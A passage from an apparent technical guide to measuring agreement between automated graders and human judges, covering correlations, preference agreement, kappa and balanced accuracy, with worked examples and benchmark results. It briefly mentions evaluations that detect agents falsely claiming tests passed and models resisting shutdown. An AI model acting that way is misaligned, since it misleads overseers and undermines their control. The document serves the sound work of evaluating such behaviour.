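The Pearson correlation is 0.995, the Spearman correlation is 0, and preference agreement is 40%. The grader correctly puts run 5 last, so it gets the four pairs that include run 5 right, but it reverses the other six. The Pearson correlation is nearly perfect because run 5 is so far from the other runs that it contributes about 80% of the numerator of the formula.

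These figures are all correct. The grader would work well for a developer who wanted to find disastrous runs. If the developer used it to pick the best run, it would choose run 1, which the person placed fourth, though the loss would be only 0.3 points.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

In the earlier example with an easy task and a hard one, the person gives the two easy runs 8 and 9 and the two hard runs 2 and 3. The grader gives the same runs 9, 8, 3 and 2, so it reverses the person's preference on both tasks. Both sets of scores average 5.5. The person's distances from the average are 2.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −2.5, and the grader's are 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. For each run, the product of the two distances is 8.75, so the numerator of the Pearson formula is 35. The denominator is 37, which makes the pooled Pearson correlation 35/37, or about 0.95. The pooled Spearman correlation is lower, at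 0.6, but still positive. Within each task, both correlations are −1.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* helps explain this by proving that the Pearson correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between their gaps over all possible pairs. The four runs make six pairs. In the two pairs within a task, the person's gap and the grader's gap are each 1 point but in opposite directions, so their product is −1. In the four pairs across tasks, the gaps are 5 to 7 points in the same direction, so the products are 35 or 36. These four products add up to 142, and the two reversals reduce that total by 2.

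The same study found a real case of this in a 2024 test of 26 metrics for English–German translation. Two of the three sentinel metrics in that test used only the source sentence or a reference translation as input, not the translation being scored. Each therefore gave every system's translation of a sentence the same score, which showed no preference between them. Pooled Pearson still ranked these two metrics 13th and 15th, ahead of BLEU, a long-established metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

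Calculating a correlation for each task and then averaging removes the comparisons across tasks, but it works poorly when tasks have few runs. With two runs and no ties, each task's correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the average is preference agreement on another scale. With four or five runs, a task where people's scores ranged from 8.9 to 9.0 counts as much as one where they ranged from 1 to 9, so tiny differences in score can affect the result as much as large ones.

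### When the size of a mistake matters

Preference agreement has a similar problem because it counts every pair equally. Suppose a person compares two booking runs on each of four tasks. On three tasks, one run's confirmation message is slightly clearer. On the fourth, one run books the right flight and the other books one for the wrong date.

| Task | Person's gap | Grader X's gap | Grader Y's gap |
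|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +8 | −8 | +8 |

Grader X's preference agreement is 75% and grader Y's is 25%. But most developers would rather have Y, because X strongly prefers the run that booked the wrong date, while Y's only mistakes are about wording.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a measure for this situation called Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP. It correlates the gaps instead of the scores and uses only gaps within a task. Each pair goes in twice, once in each direction, which makes the average gap zero and simplifies the formula to

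PDP = Σ(human gap × grader gap) / √(Σ(human gap)² × Σ(grader gap)²)

For grader X this is (1 + 1 + 1 − 64)/67, or −0.91, and for grader Y it is +0.91. In the example with the easy and hard tasks, PDP is −1 because it leaves out the pairs that produced the high pooled correlation.

The researchers checked whether PDP follows the seriousness of errors. They took translations in which people had marked and weighted every error. For each type of error, they built an artificial metric that perfectly detected that type and no other. They then ranked these metrics by PDP and by pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties. PDP's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the average seriousness of each error type, compared with 0.30 for pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy's ranking was more closely related to how common the errors were (0.66, compared with 0.40 for PDP).

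They also treated two extra rounds of human scores as metrics, assuming that people should beat automatic metrics. For English–German translation in 2023, PDP ranked the human rounds first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. For Chinese–English, they ranked second and fifth under PDP, and eighth and seventh under pairwise accuracy. This supports PDP if people do beat automatic metrics, but a new metric could in principle be more consistent than a second group of people.

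PDP's weakness is that a few large gaps can decide the result. In the booking example, the fourth task contributes 64 of the 67 points in the bottom line. If the person had typed a 1 instead of a 9 by mistake, PDP would probably favour the wrong grader. PDP deteriorated more than pairwise accuracy when the researchers replaced one score in their data with an extreme value, but less when they added random noise to all the scores. They suggest inspecting the data for extreme values and capping them.

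### What translation researchers tried

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers of an annual competition for translation metrics repeatedly changed how they handled these problems. One part of the competition tests how well metrics rank whole translation systems, using each system's average score. The organisers used Spearman correlation from 2007 to 2013, then switched to Pearson in 2014 because Spearman penalised swapping two nearly equal systems as heavily as swapping two very different ones.

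*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) showed that Pearson depends too much on unusual systems. One terrible system can make a metric look good, as run 5 did in the first example. In 2021 the organisers adopted pairwise accuracy, which Kocmi and colleagues had used. It is preference agreement applied to systems instead of runs. Thompson and colleagues point out that this brought back the problem that had made the organisers drop Spearman, because pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between systems.

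In 2023 the organisers combined four measures with equal weight, two based on pairwise accuracy and two on Pearson correlation. The choice of measure affected which metric ranked first. The metric in *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), which used GPT-4 to mark translation errors, had the highest pairwise accuracy for systems, at 96.5% against 95.2% for XCOMET-Ensemble. On the combined measure, XCOMET-Ensemble led by 0.825 to 0.802. The difference in accuracy was not statistically reliable, but the organisers' significance tests put the GPT-4 metric in a lower group than XCOMET-Ensemble on the combined measure.

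Kocmi and Federmann objected to using Pearson correlation, especially with as few as 12 systems. They also argued that human translation scores needn't rise in a straight line with quality, because the scoring scheme assigns each error a fixed weight of 0.1, 1, 5 or 25 points. The objections are reasonable, but they had an interest in the outcome, since their metric did better without Pearson and Kocmi had helped to introduce pairwise accuracy.

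Thompson and colleagues' own solution, soft pairwise accuracy, gives partial credit based on how sure people and the metric are. For each pair of systems, a computer repeatedly shuffles which translation belongs to which system and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that the two look equal. The credit for each pair is

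1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and the final score is the average over all pairs. Suppose the human scores clearly favour system A, with a p-value of 0.01. A metric with a p-value of 0.45 leans very slightly towards A and gets 0.56. A metric with a p-value of 0.55 leans very slightly towards B and gets 0.46. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give these two nearly identical metrics 1 and 0.

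Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. In one test with 14 translation systems, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, and five of the metrics shared the same score. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163. The competition adopted it in 2024 and kept it in 2025.

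It is less suited to single runs of an agent, because the shuffling needs many scores for each system, but a developer could use it to compare two versions of an agent over a hundred tasks. It also measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than the size of the difference, so with enough tasks, a small but consistent gap gets a p-value near 0, just as a large one does. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) makes a related criticism, that p-values measure neither effect size nor calibrated probability.

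Gao and colleagues judge metrics by how much human work they save. Suppose people score two agents on 100 tasks, and a grader scores them on those 100 and on another 1,000. The developer can then estimate the difference between the agents as

λ × (grader's average gap on the 1,000) + average of (human gap − λ × grader's gap) on the 100

The second part corrects the grader's bias, and the developer sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the grader has scored far more tasks than people have, the share of human scoring saved is roughly the square of the Pearson correlation between the human gaps and the grader's gaps. With a correlation of 0.6, the developer would need about 36% less human scoring.

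Because the correlation is squared, −0.6 saves as much as 0.6. A grader that reliably reverses human preferences would score very low on preference agreement, but it would be useful here because the reversal can be detected from the 100 human-scored tasks. On translation data, ranking metrics by this saving gave results closer to PDP's ranking than to those from Pearson, Spearman or soft pairwise accuracy on whole systems. The method needs human scores every time, so it doesn't help someone who wants the grader to work alone.

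All these measures also depend on which systems researchers compare. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, separated human translation scores into fluency and accuracy of meaning. In five competition datasets, the systems differed much more in meaning than in fluency. The overall human ranking matched the ranking by meaning on 96% of pairs and the ranking by fluency on 76%, so a metric that measured only meaning would have done very well. When the researchers built artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the figures changed to 62% for meaning and 82% for fluency. Similarly, if a set of booking runs differs mostly in whether the flight was right, a grader that checks bookings well will score well on it, even if it can't judge tone.

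### A study of agents where two graders swap places

Qin and colleagues calculated both preference agreement and correlation when they tested their checklist method, GCPC, against human judgements. They used 96 runs, eight from each of 12 SkillsBench tasks. Five annotators completed 25 assignments, each covering all eight runs of a task, and at least two people judged every task. In each assignment, the annotator rated the overall progress of every run and compared runs with one another. They saw the checklist only after that, and then judged some of its items. They didn't know the automated scores or whether the runs had passed, although they could tell from some logs which software had run the agent.

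The researchers compared GCPC with three other graders that also read only the logs. Two of them, the single-score (holistic) grader and the generic checklist, were also in the researchers' test against the verifier. The third was TICK, an earlier method designed for grading chatbot answers. It uses a language model to write yes/no questions for each task.

| Grader | Preference agreement | Spearman correlation with ratings |
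|---|---|---|
| GCPC | 0.730 | 0.382 |
| TICK | 0.691 | 0.162 |
| Holistic grader | 0.613 | 0.218 |
| Generic checklist | 0.569 | 0.132 |

GCPC ranks first and the generic checklist last on both measures. TICK ranks above the holistic grader on preference agreement but below it on correlation, so a developer's choice between those two would depend on the measure used.

The evidence for the swap is weak. The 95% interval for the holistic grader's correlation runs from 0.067 to 0.390, and TICK's correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so either grader's true correlation could be the higher one. GCPC's interval, from 0.114 to 0.628, also covers most of the holistic grader's. The preference figures have no published intervals. Eight runs on each of 12 tasks make at most 336 pairs. If the pairs were independent, each grader's margin would be about ±5 points, but they share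 runs and tasks, so the true margin is wider and TICK's eight-point lead may also be due to chance.

The graders' preference figures also cover different numbers of pairs, because of ties and missing scores. If TICK tied often and those pairs were dropped, its 0.691 would cover only the pairs it scored differently. If it tied on a third of the pairs and the holistic grader tied on none, counting each tie as half an agreement would lower TICK's figure to 0.627 and almost eliminate its lead.

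If the swap is real, pooling runs from different tasks could explain it. The correlations appear to combine runs from all 12 tasks, while the preferences compare runs of the same task. TICK writes different questions for each task, so a score of 0.8 on one task's questions may represent less progress than 0.6 on another's. That would lower its pooled correlation without affecting its preferences within a task. GCPC also uses a different list for each task and still has the highest correlation of the four, so this can't be the only factor.

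The ratings were noisy. Annotators' agreement on overall progress had an alpha of only 0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If this is roughly the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of two people's ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.466/1.466, or 0.64. Even a perfect grader would then correlate with that average at only about √0.64, or 0.80. GCPC's 0.382 is far below this, so noise in the ratings can explain only part of the gap.

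Many ratings were also close to the top of the scale. Runs that passed the official check averaged 8.86 out of 10, and runs that failed still averaged 7.88, probably because the logs often didn't show what was wrong with the finished work. People who give two runs the same high rating may still prefer one when they compare them directly, so preferences can show differences that don't appear in the ratings.

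Including the official result in GCPC barely changed its correlation with the ratings, which was 0.384, but lowered its preference agreement by seven points, to 0.656. One likely reason is that the official result separates runs that looked equally good to people reading the logs. Preference agreement therefore favours the version based on logs alone, while correlation gives no reason to choose between the two.

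### Four measures on the same reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In its method, a language model writes weighted criteria for each task and scores the agent's report alongside a reference report. The overall score is the total for the agent's report divided by the sum of the two reports' totals. The researchers added the reference report because the model tended to give every report a high score without one.

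The human comparison covered 50 tasks in Chinese, with reports by four agents on each. Three experts scored every report, which took 225 hours in total. The four reports on each task make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs in all. In each pair, the preferred report was the one with the higher average expert score.

The researchers calculated preference agreement and three correlations. The first correlation compares the four agents' average scores over all the tasks. The other two, Pearson and Spearman, compare the four reports within each task and are then averaged over tasks, leaving out 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were too inconsistent.

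| Grader | Preference agreement | Pearson, agents' averages | Pearson within tasks | Spearman within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.591 |
| Full method, o4-mini | 70.9% | 0.971 | 0.595 | 0.590 |
| Full method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.8% | 0.965 | 0.582 | 0.636 |
| Full method, o3 | 68.1% | 0.962 | 0.576 | 0.524 |
| Simple scoring prompt | 58.9% | 0.989 | 0.403 | 0.438 |

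The simple prompt has by far the lowest preference agreement, but its correlation for the agents' averages is the second highest. That correlation uses only four points, and averaging over 50 tasks removed most of the noise from each. Two of the four agents were clearly better than the other two. If a grader swapped the top two agents' scores with each other, and did the same for the bottom two, its averages would still correlate with the benchmark's published scores at about 0.84. The full method's correlation of 0.995 is therefore poor evidence that it can tell which of two reports on the same task is better.

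Preference agreement and the within-task correlations mostly favour the same graders. The simple prompt comes last and o3 second to last on all three measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest Spearman correlation and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on the other two measures, but the differences are small enough that a few swapped reports could account for them. These models are now old, so the comparison is more useful for understanding the measures than for choosing a grader.

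The experts agreed with one another on 68.4% of comparisons, less often than the full method with Gemini agreed with them. This comparison favours the grader if the researchers measured its agreement against the experts' average, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person. The paper's formula uses that average on 300 pairs, but Claude's exact figure, 70.78%, is not a whole number of pairs out of 300. All the published rates fit a total of 900, so the researchers may have compared the grader with each expert separately, or averaged three rounds of grading.

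The experts and the graders read only the final reports. An agent that searched carefully and one that found its sources by luck could get the same score, so the results may not apply to judgements of how an agent worked.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also studied research reports, and the same scoring formula came first on both measures. Three experts rated 72 reports, six on each of 12 topics, for breadth, depth and overall quality. The researchers kept the grader's verdicts on individual rubric items fixed and changed only the formula that combined them. For overall quality, counting the satisfied items gave a Spearman correlation of 0.597 with the experts. Giving equal weight to each level of detail raised it to 0.718, and the researchers' own formula, which combines breadth and depth, reached 0.833. Their formula also came first on Kendall's tau, which compares reports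 in pairs, and it led on both measures for breadth and depth separately.

Huang and colleagues calculated preference agreement and correlation within each topic, from the same reports and expert ratings. In Qin and colleagues' study, the two measures used different human judgements and probably different groupings of runs. A developer who gets conflicting results should therefore recalculate both measures from one set of ratings, on the same pairs and within tasks. If the results still conflict, the developer can check the pairs whose human ratings differ most to see whether the grader with the better preference agreement is making the more serious mistakes.

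## When is agreement on the scores themselves needed?

Suppose people score four runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, and a grader gives the same runs 4, 5, 6 and 7. The grader puts all six pairs in the same order as people do, so preference agreement is 100%, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1. But the grader scores every run three points higher than people do. If the pass mark is 5, people fail all four runs and the grader passes three of them.

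Preference agreement doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so it would also be 100% if the grader gave 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. This matters to a developer who compares scores with a fixed pass mark, counts the runs above it, or reports how much an agent has improved.

### Comparing scores directly

Exact agreement is the share of items to which the grader and a person give the same score or label. In the example it is 0 out of 4. It suits yes/no verdicts, but it is harsh on longer scales because it treats a 7 against an 8 the same as a 7 against a 1. Mean absolute error, the average difference between the two scores ignoring direction, is often more useful there. Bias is the average difference with direction included. In the example both are 3 points, and they are equal in size only when every error goes the same way.

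Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark 56 projects by undergraduate students and compared the marks with those of human teaching assistants. The comparison covered 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total. The projects were code and papers written by students, not agent trajectories, but the graders worked from a rubric in much the same way. Four of the seven show the range of results:

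| Grader | Mean absolute error | Bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of the seven graders, but its scores were about 41 points too low on average. Haiku 4.5's average score was much closer to correct, but its correlation was the lowest. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a fairly high correlation and an average score close to correct, so a developer can sometimes get both from one grader.

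Opus's marks look easier to correct than Haiku's. Nearly all of Opus's errors were in the same direction, so adding 41 points to every mark would remove the average error, although marks for individual projects could still be far off. Haiku's errors went in both directions, so no single correction would fix them.

A grader can also have a small scoring error even if it can't tell good work from bad. If the teaching assistants gave most projects between 70 and 90, a grader that gave every project 80 would be within 10 points on all of those. In a separate test, Alexander made eight copies of one project and planted an error in seven of them. Haiku gave all eight copies full marks. The other six graders all gave 0 to one copy, which contained randomly generated data that the project described as downloaded.

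### Correcting for chance

Pass/fail verdicts have a similar problem. If people fail 90 of 100 runs, a grader that fails everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the person would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. To calculate it, multiply the two pass rates, multiply the two fail rates, and add the results. For the grader that fails everything, this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second grader passes 10 runs, five of which people also passed. It also agrees with people on 90 runs, but its chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44. Kappa is negative when agreement is worse than chance.

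The correction makes a large difference in *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system takes records of deployed agents and cuts each one off just before the agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. Another model then writes the next turn. Three graders score that turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if their average is at least 4. The graders therefore judge a single turn in context, not a whole run.

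Two people independently scored 84 of these responses. The panel's verdict matched a person's 81.0% of the time, as often as the two people matched each other. But people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a grader that failed everything would have matched them 83.3% of the time.

The panel's chance agreement was about 68%, which gives a kappa of 0.40, so it did better than a grader that fails everything. Kappa between the annotators was 0.31. Each set of human verdicts contained 14 passes, but only six responses passed in both. The panel may have agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other, but with only 84 responses, the margin of error on the annotators' kappa is roughly ±0.3, so the difference could easily be chance. Part of the disagreement probably came from the rubrics, because the annotators' most common complaint was unclear boundaries between neighbouring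 scores.

Using kappa instead of raw agreement can also change which grader looks better. On the three-model panel, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people more often than Claude Opus 4.8 (79.8% against 76.2%), but its kappa was lower (0.31 against 0.35). People failed many of the responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the stricter grader, matched more of those fails. But it passed 46% of the responses that people passed, while Opus passed 68%.

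A single kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. The TraceDance panel was lenient, giving an average score of 2.46 where people gave 1.68. It passed 19 of the 84 responses, and people had failed more than half of those 19.

Min and colleagues also tried other pass marks. Lowering the mark from 4 to 3 raised the pass rate from 8.1% to 26.8% on tests where the model had to check something before proceeding. But the top-ranked model and the order of the four groups of tests stayed the same under every pass mark.

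### When misconduct is rare

Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose a grader flags 90% of the runs that contain misconduct and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. If half of all runs contain misconduct, it agrees with people on 90% of runs and its kappa is 0.80. If only 5% do, it still agrees on 90%, but the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 82%, so kappa falls to 0.43. Kappas from tests with different pass rates, such as TraceDance's 0.40 and the 0.788 for Odysseys' rubric items, are therefore a poor guide to which grader is better.

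Raw agreement is an even worse measure in this situation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases, especially in one misuse category, where judges mostly gave the same verdicts but their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, which doesn't change with the mix of runs. It is the average of the share of misconduct runs that the grader flags and the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag, and it is 90% in both versions of the example. Youden's J gives the same information. It is the share of misconduct runs flagged minus the share of clean runs flagged, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Mohammadi's paired discrimination is the same calculation on matched pairs.

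The two shares also show how far a grader distorts a rate:

reported rate = true rate × share of misconduct flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of clean runs flagged

If a grader flags 90% of runs with misconduct and 10% of clean runs, and the true misconduct rate is 5%, it flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of all runs. About two thirds of the flagged runs are clean. Preference agreement doesn't reveal this, because on pairs with one clean run and one misconduct run, the grader's agreement is 90% whatever the true rate is, with half credit for ties.

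A developer who knows both shares can turn the formula round:

true rate = (reported rate − share of clean runs flagged) / J

The correction gives the right answer here, since (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8 is 5%. But it is fragile when misconduct is rare. If the grader wrongly flagged 12% of clean runs in a new batch instead of 10%, the developer would estimate 7.4%. The correction also becomes less reliable as J gets smaller.

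### Similar preferences, half the pass rate

Two graders can do equally well at comparing pairs of runs and still report very different success rates. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Its grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the whole run, including screenshots, and passes or fails it. Four people labelled 128 runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers tried several other models as graders on the same runs.

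| Grader | Runs passed | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 50 | 6 | 8 | 89% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 | 1 | 27 | 78% | 0.51 |

These error counts imply that people passed 52 runs, or 41%. (The paper also gives a human pass rate of 35.2%, which doesn't fit the counts.) If we pair every run that people passed with every run they failed, and drop ties, both graders favour the right run in more than 98% of the remaining pairs. Yet GPT-5.4's grades give a success rate of 20%, about half the human figure. Counting ties as half correct separates the two graders, at 88% and 73%, but it doesn't show that the larger model's fault is being too strict.

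An overall success rate can also be nearly right because errors cancel. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 50 runs and people passed 52. But its only errors on 26 single-app tasks were three wrong passes, and its only errors on 58 multi-app tasks were five wrong fails. The success rate it reported was therefore about 12 points too high on the first group and 9 points too low on the second. The counts are small, but if the pattern is real, moving the pass mark in either direction would improve one group's figure and make the other's worse.

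### Bloom's threshold of seven

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom reports rates of this kind (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher names one behaviour, such as a model resisting its own shutdown. The tool generates scenarios that might bring the behaviour out and runs the model through them. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main figure is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

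To choose a grader, the researchers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and calculated the Spearman correlation between their scores and each candidate's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47, according to Anthropic's announcement of the tool.

A rank correlation doesn't measure whether a grader and people agree on which transcripts reach a threshold. If Opus scored every transcript one point higher than people did, the correlation would barely change, but every transcript that people scored 6 would reach the threshold and count towards the headline figure.

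Besides reporting the correlation, Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus and people agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. Since the high group starts at the threshold, this is better evidence for the headline figure than the 0.86 correlation. But they show the result as a diagram and don't say how often Opus and people agreed on whether a transcript reached 7. They also examined the few transcripts that one side scored low and the other high, and found no systematic error. That check left out smaller disagreements, but scoring a transcript 6 instead of 7 changes the headline figure as much as scoring it 2 instead of 9.

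Anthropic argues in its announcement that agreement at the extremes matters most because the tool relies on thresholds. That argument is reasonable if nearly all transcripts score 1 or 2, or 9 or 10. If many score between 5 and 8, the rate depends heavily on close decisions at the threshold, and the 40 transcripts can't include many of those. A direct test would be to have people decide whether each transcript deserves at least a 7, then count how many the grader wrongly includes and how many it wrongly leaves out.

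The researchers also checked whether Bloom can tell models apart. They used instructions to give a model ten different quirks, such as flattery. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. For the tenth, a manual review found that the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often as the altered one. This supports using Bloom to compare models, but it is much weaker evidence that a reported rate of 30% means people would find the behaviour in 30% of transcripts.

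### Advice on reporting agreement

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) tested 21 language models as graders that compared two answers directly. On MT-Bench, a collection of human judgements about chat answers, the models matched people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper recommends reporting kappa, or another chance-corrected measure, as the main figure.

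That is good advice for pass/fail labels, but the MT-Bench comparison exaggerates the effect of chance. The percentages leave out pairs that people rated as ties, while the kappas appear to include them. With three equally common answers, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap between the percentages and the kappas therefore probably comes from how ties are treated. The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but chance agreement between two similar sets of labels is lowest when all labels are equally common.

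Kappa adds very little to preference agreement when there are no ties. If the better run is equally likely to appear first or second, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2A − 1, where A is preference agreement. This value also equals Kendall's tau. Kappa is more useful for pass/fail labels, because their chance agreement changes from one test to the next.

Norman and colleagues also advise repeating each judgement, swapping the order of the answers and using at least two benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on every repetition but favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A grader that scores each run separately cannot have this bias, but it can repeat a wrong score just as consistently. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. This supports testing graders on more than one kind of material.

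*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveys 24 papers on language-model graders. In those papers, researchers handle ties, abstentions and invalid answers in different ways and rarely explain their choice. In a worked example with 100 items, kappa is 0.42 if abstentions are dropped, 0.39 if they count as a no, and 0.37 if they count as a third label.

On yes/no labels, the Pearson, Spearman and tau-b correlations are equal, so reporting all three adds no evidence. When agreement is better than chance, kappa equals this correlation if the grader and the people pass the same share of items, and is lower if they don't. For GPT-5.4 Mini in iOSWorld, the correlation and kappa are both 0.77. For the much stricter GPT-5.4, the error counts give a correlation of 0.57 and a kappa of 0.51.

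None of these figures shows the direction of the errors, because they would all stay the same if the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails were swapped. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to publish the four counts behind them: correct passes, wrong passes, correct fails and wrong fails. These counts are more useful than any single figure because readers can calculate agreement, kappa, balanced accuracy and both pass rates from them.

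For scores with several levels, they suggest a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. One common version is

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

In the example that opened this section, the human and grader scores always differ by 3, so the average squared difference is 9. Matching each human score with every grader score gives an average squared difference of 11.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 9/11.5, or 0.22, although the correlation is 1.

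A gap like that suggests a difference in level, which a developer may be able to correct. If both figures are low, correcting the level won't be enough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three graders with one another and found nearly the same values for agreement on scores and for rank correlation. It concluded that the low agreement on some criteria was not only due to some graders giving higher scores than others. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a grader to pass both kinds of test, first a minimum correlation with people's scores and then a kappa close to the average among human annotators.

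### Measuring an improvement

A constant error in a grader's scores cancels out when a developer compares two versions of an agent, unless the scores reach the top of the scale. If the grader adds 3 points to every run, the difference between the versions stays the same. But if people score the old version 8 out of 10 and the new one 10, the grader gives both a 10, and its scores don't show the improvement.

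A grader that compresses the scale also understates improvements. In the booking example, the grader would report half the improvement that the person saw.

Differences in pass rates shrink in a similar way. If a grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the measured improvement is the true improvement multiplied by J. The TraceDance panel passed 61% of the responses that people passed and 15% of those that people failed, so its J is about 0.46. A ten-point rise in the human pass rate would appear as a rise of less than five points. A developer can check for this by having people and the grader score both versions on the same tasks, then comparing the average difference between versions in the human scores with that in the grader's scores.

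### Which measure fits which use

| Use of the grader | Measure that tests it | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two runs | Preference agreement within tasks, with ties reported | Reversed or missed preferences |
| Applying a pass mark | Wrong passes and wrong fails at that mark, with Cohen's kappa | Scores in the right order but too high or too low |
| Estimating a rate of misconduct | Share of misconduct runs flagged and share of clean runs flagged, with the grader's rate beside the human rate | False alarms that outnumber real cases |
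| Measuring the size of an improvement | Grader's average difference beside the human average difference on the same tasks | Scores that shrink or exaggerate differences |

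## Can one overall preference represent several criteria?

A grader can agree with people about which run is better and be wrong about why. Suppose people and a grader score two more booking runs from 0 to 1 on the same three criteria as before:

| | People, run A | People, run B | Grader, run A | Grader, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Respect for the user's limits | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
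| Efficiency | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Both totals favour run A by 0.3 points, so this pair looks like a perfect match even under measures that use the size of the gap. But the grader agrees with people only on efficiency. It ranks the two runs in the wrong order on both task completion and respect for limits. The first error lowers run A's total by 0.7 points relative to run B's, and the second raises it by the same amount.

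The match also depends on the weights. If the developer counts respect for limits double, people's totals become 1.8 for A and 1.9 for B, while the grader's become 2.5 and 1.9. People's totals now favor B and the grader's favor A, although no individual score has changed. Even with equal weights, the grader's scores would mislead a developer who wanted to improve the agent. On those scores, run A's weak point is task completion, but people's main complaint is that it ignored the user's limits.

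### Reporting agreement for each criterion

A developer can catch this by calculating preference agreement separately for each criterion and reporting it beside the overall figure. The separate figures matter when choosing a grader because two graders can have nearly equal overall accuracy but different strengths, as in PADMÉ's results.

A grader's agreement with experts on overall preferences can differ greatly from its agreement on individual rubric items. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared language-model graders with experts on 100 samples. The best grader, GPT-5-Thinking, matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time. On individual rubric items, three graders agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "not satisfied" verdicts but only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" verdicts. A grader this strict can still pick the better answer if it is equally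 strict with both. But a developer who used its item verdicts as a list of faults would waste time on many faults that the experts didn't see.

Some qualities are also much harder to grade than others. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of language models rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that agreement between LLM graders was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. It suggests using them more for clear, surface-level safety signals than for behaviour that depends on context.

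*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong passes and wrong fails for each yes/no checklist item as well as overall, so that developers can see which items to rewrite.

High agreement on every criterion can also be misleading because of the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects all of a rater's scores. If people and the grader both prefer run A and so score it higher on everything, they will agree on every criterion without having judged any separately.

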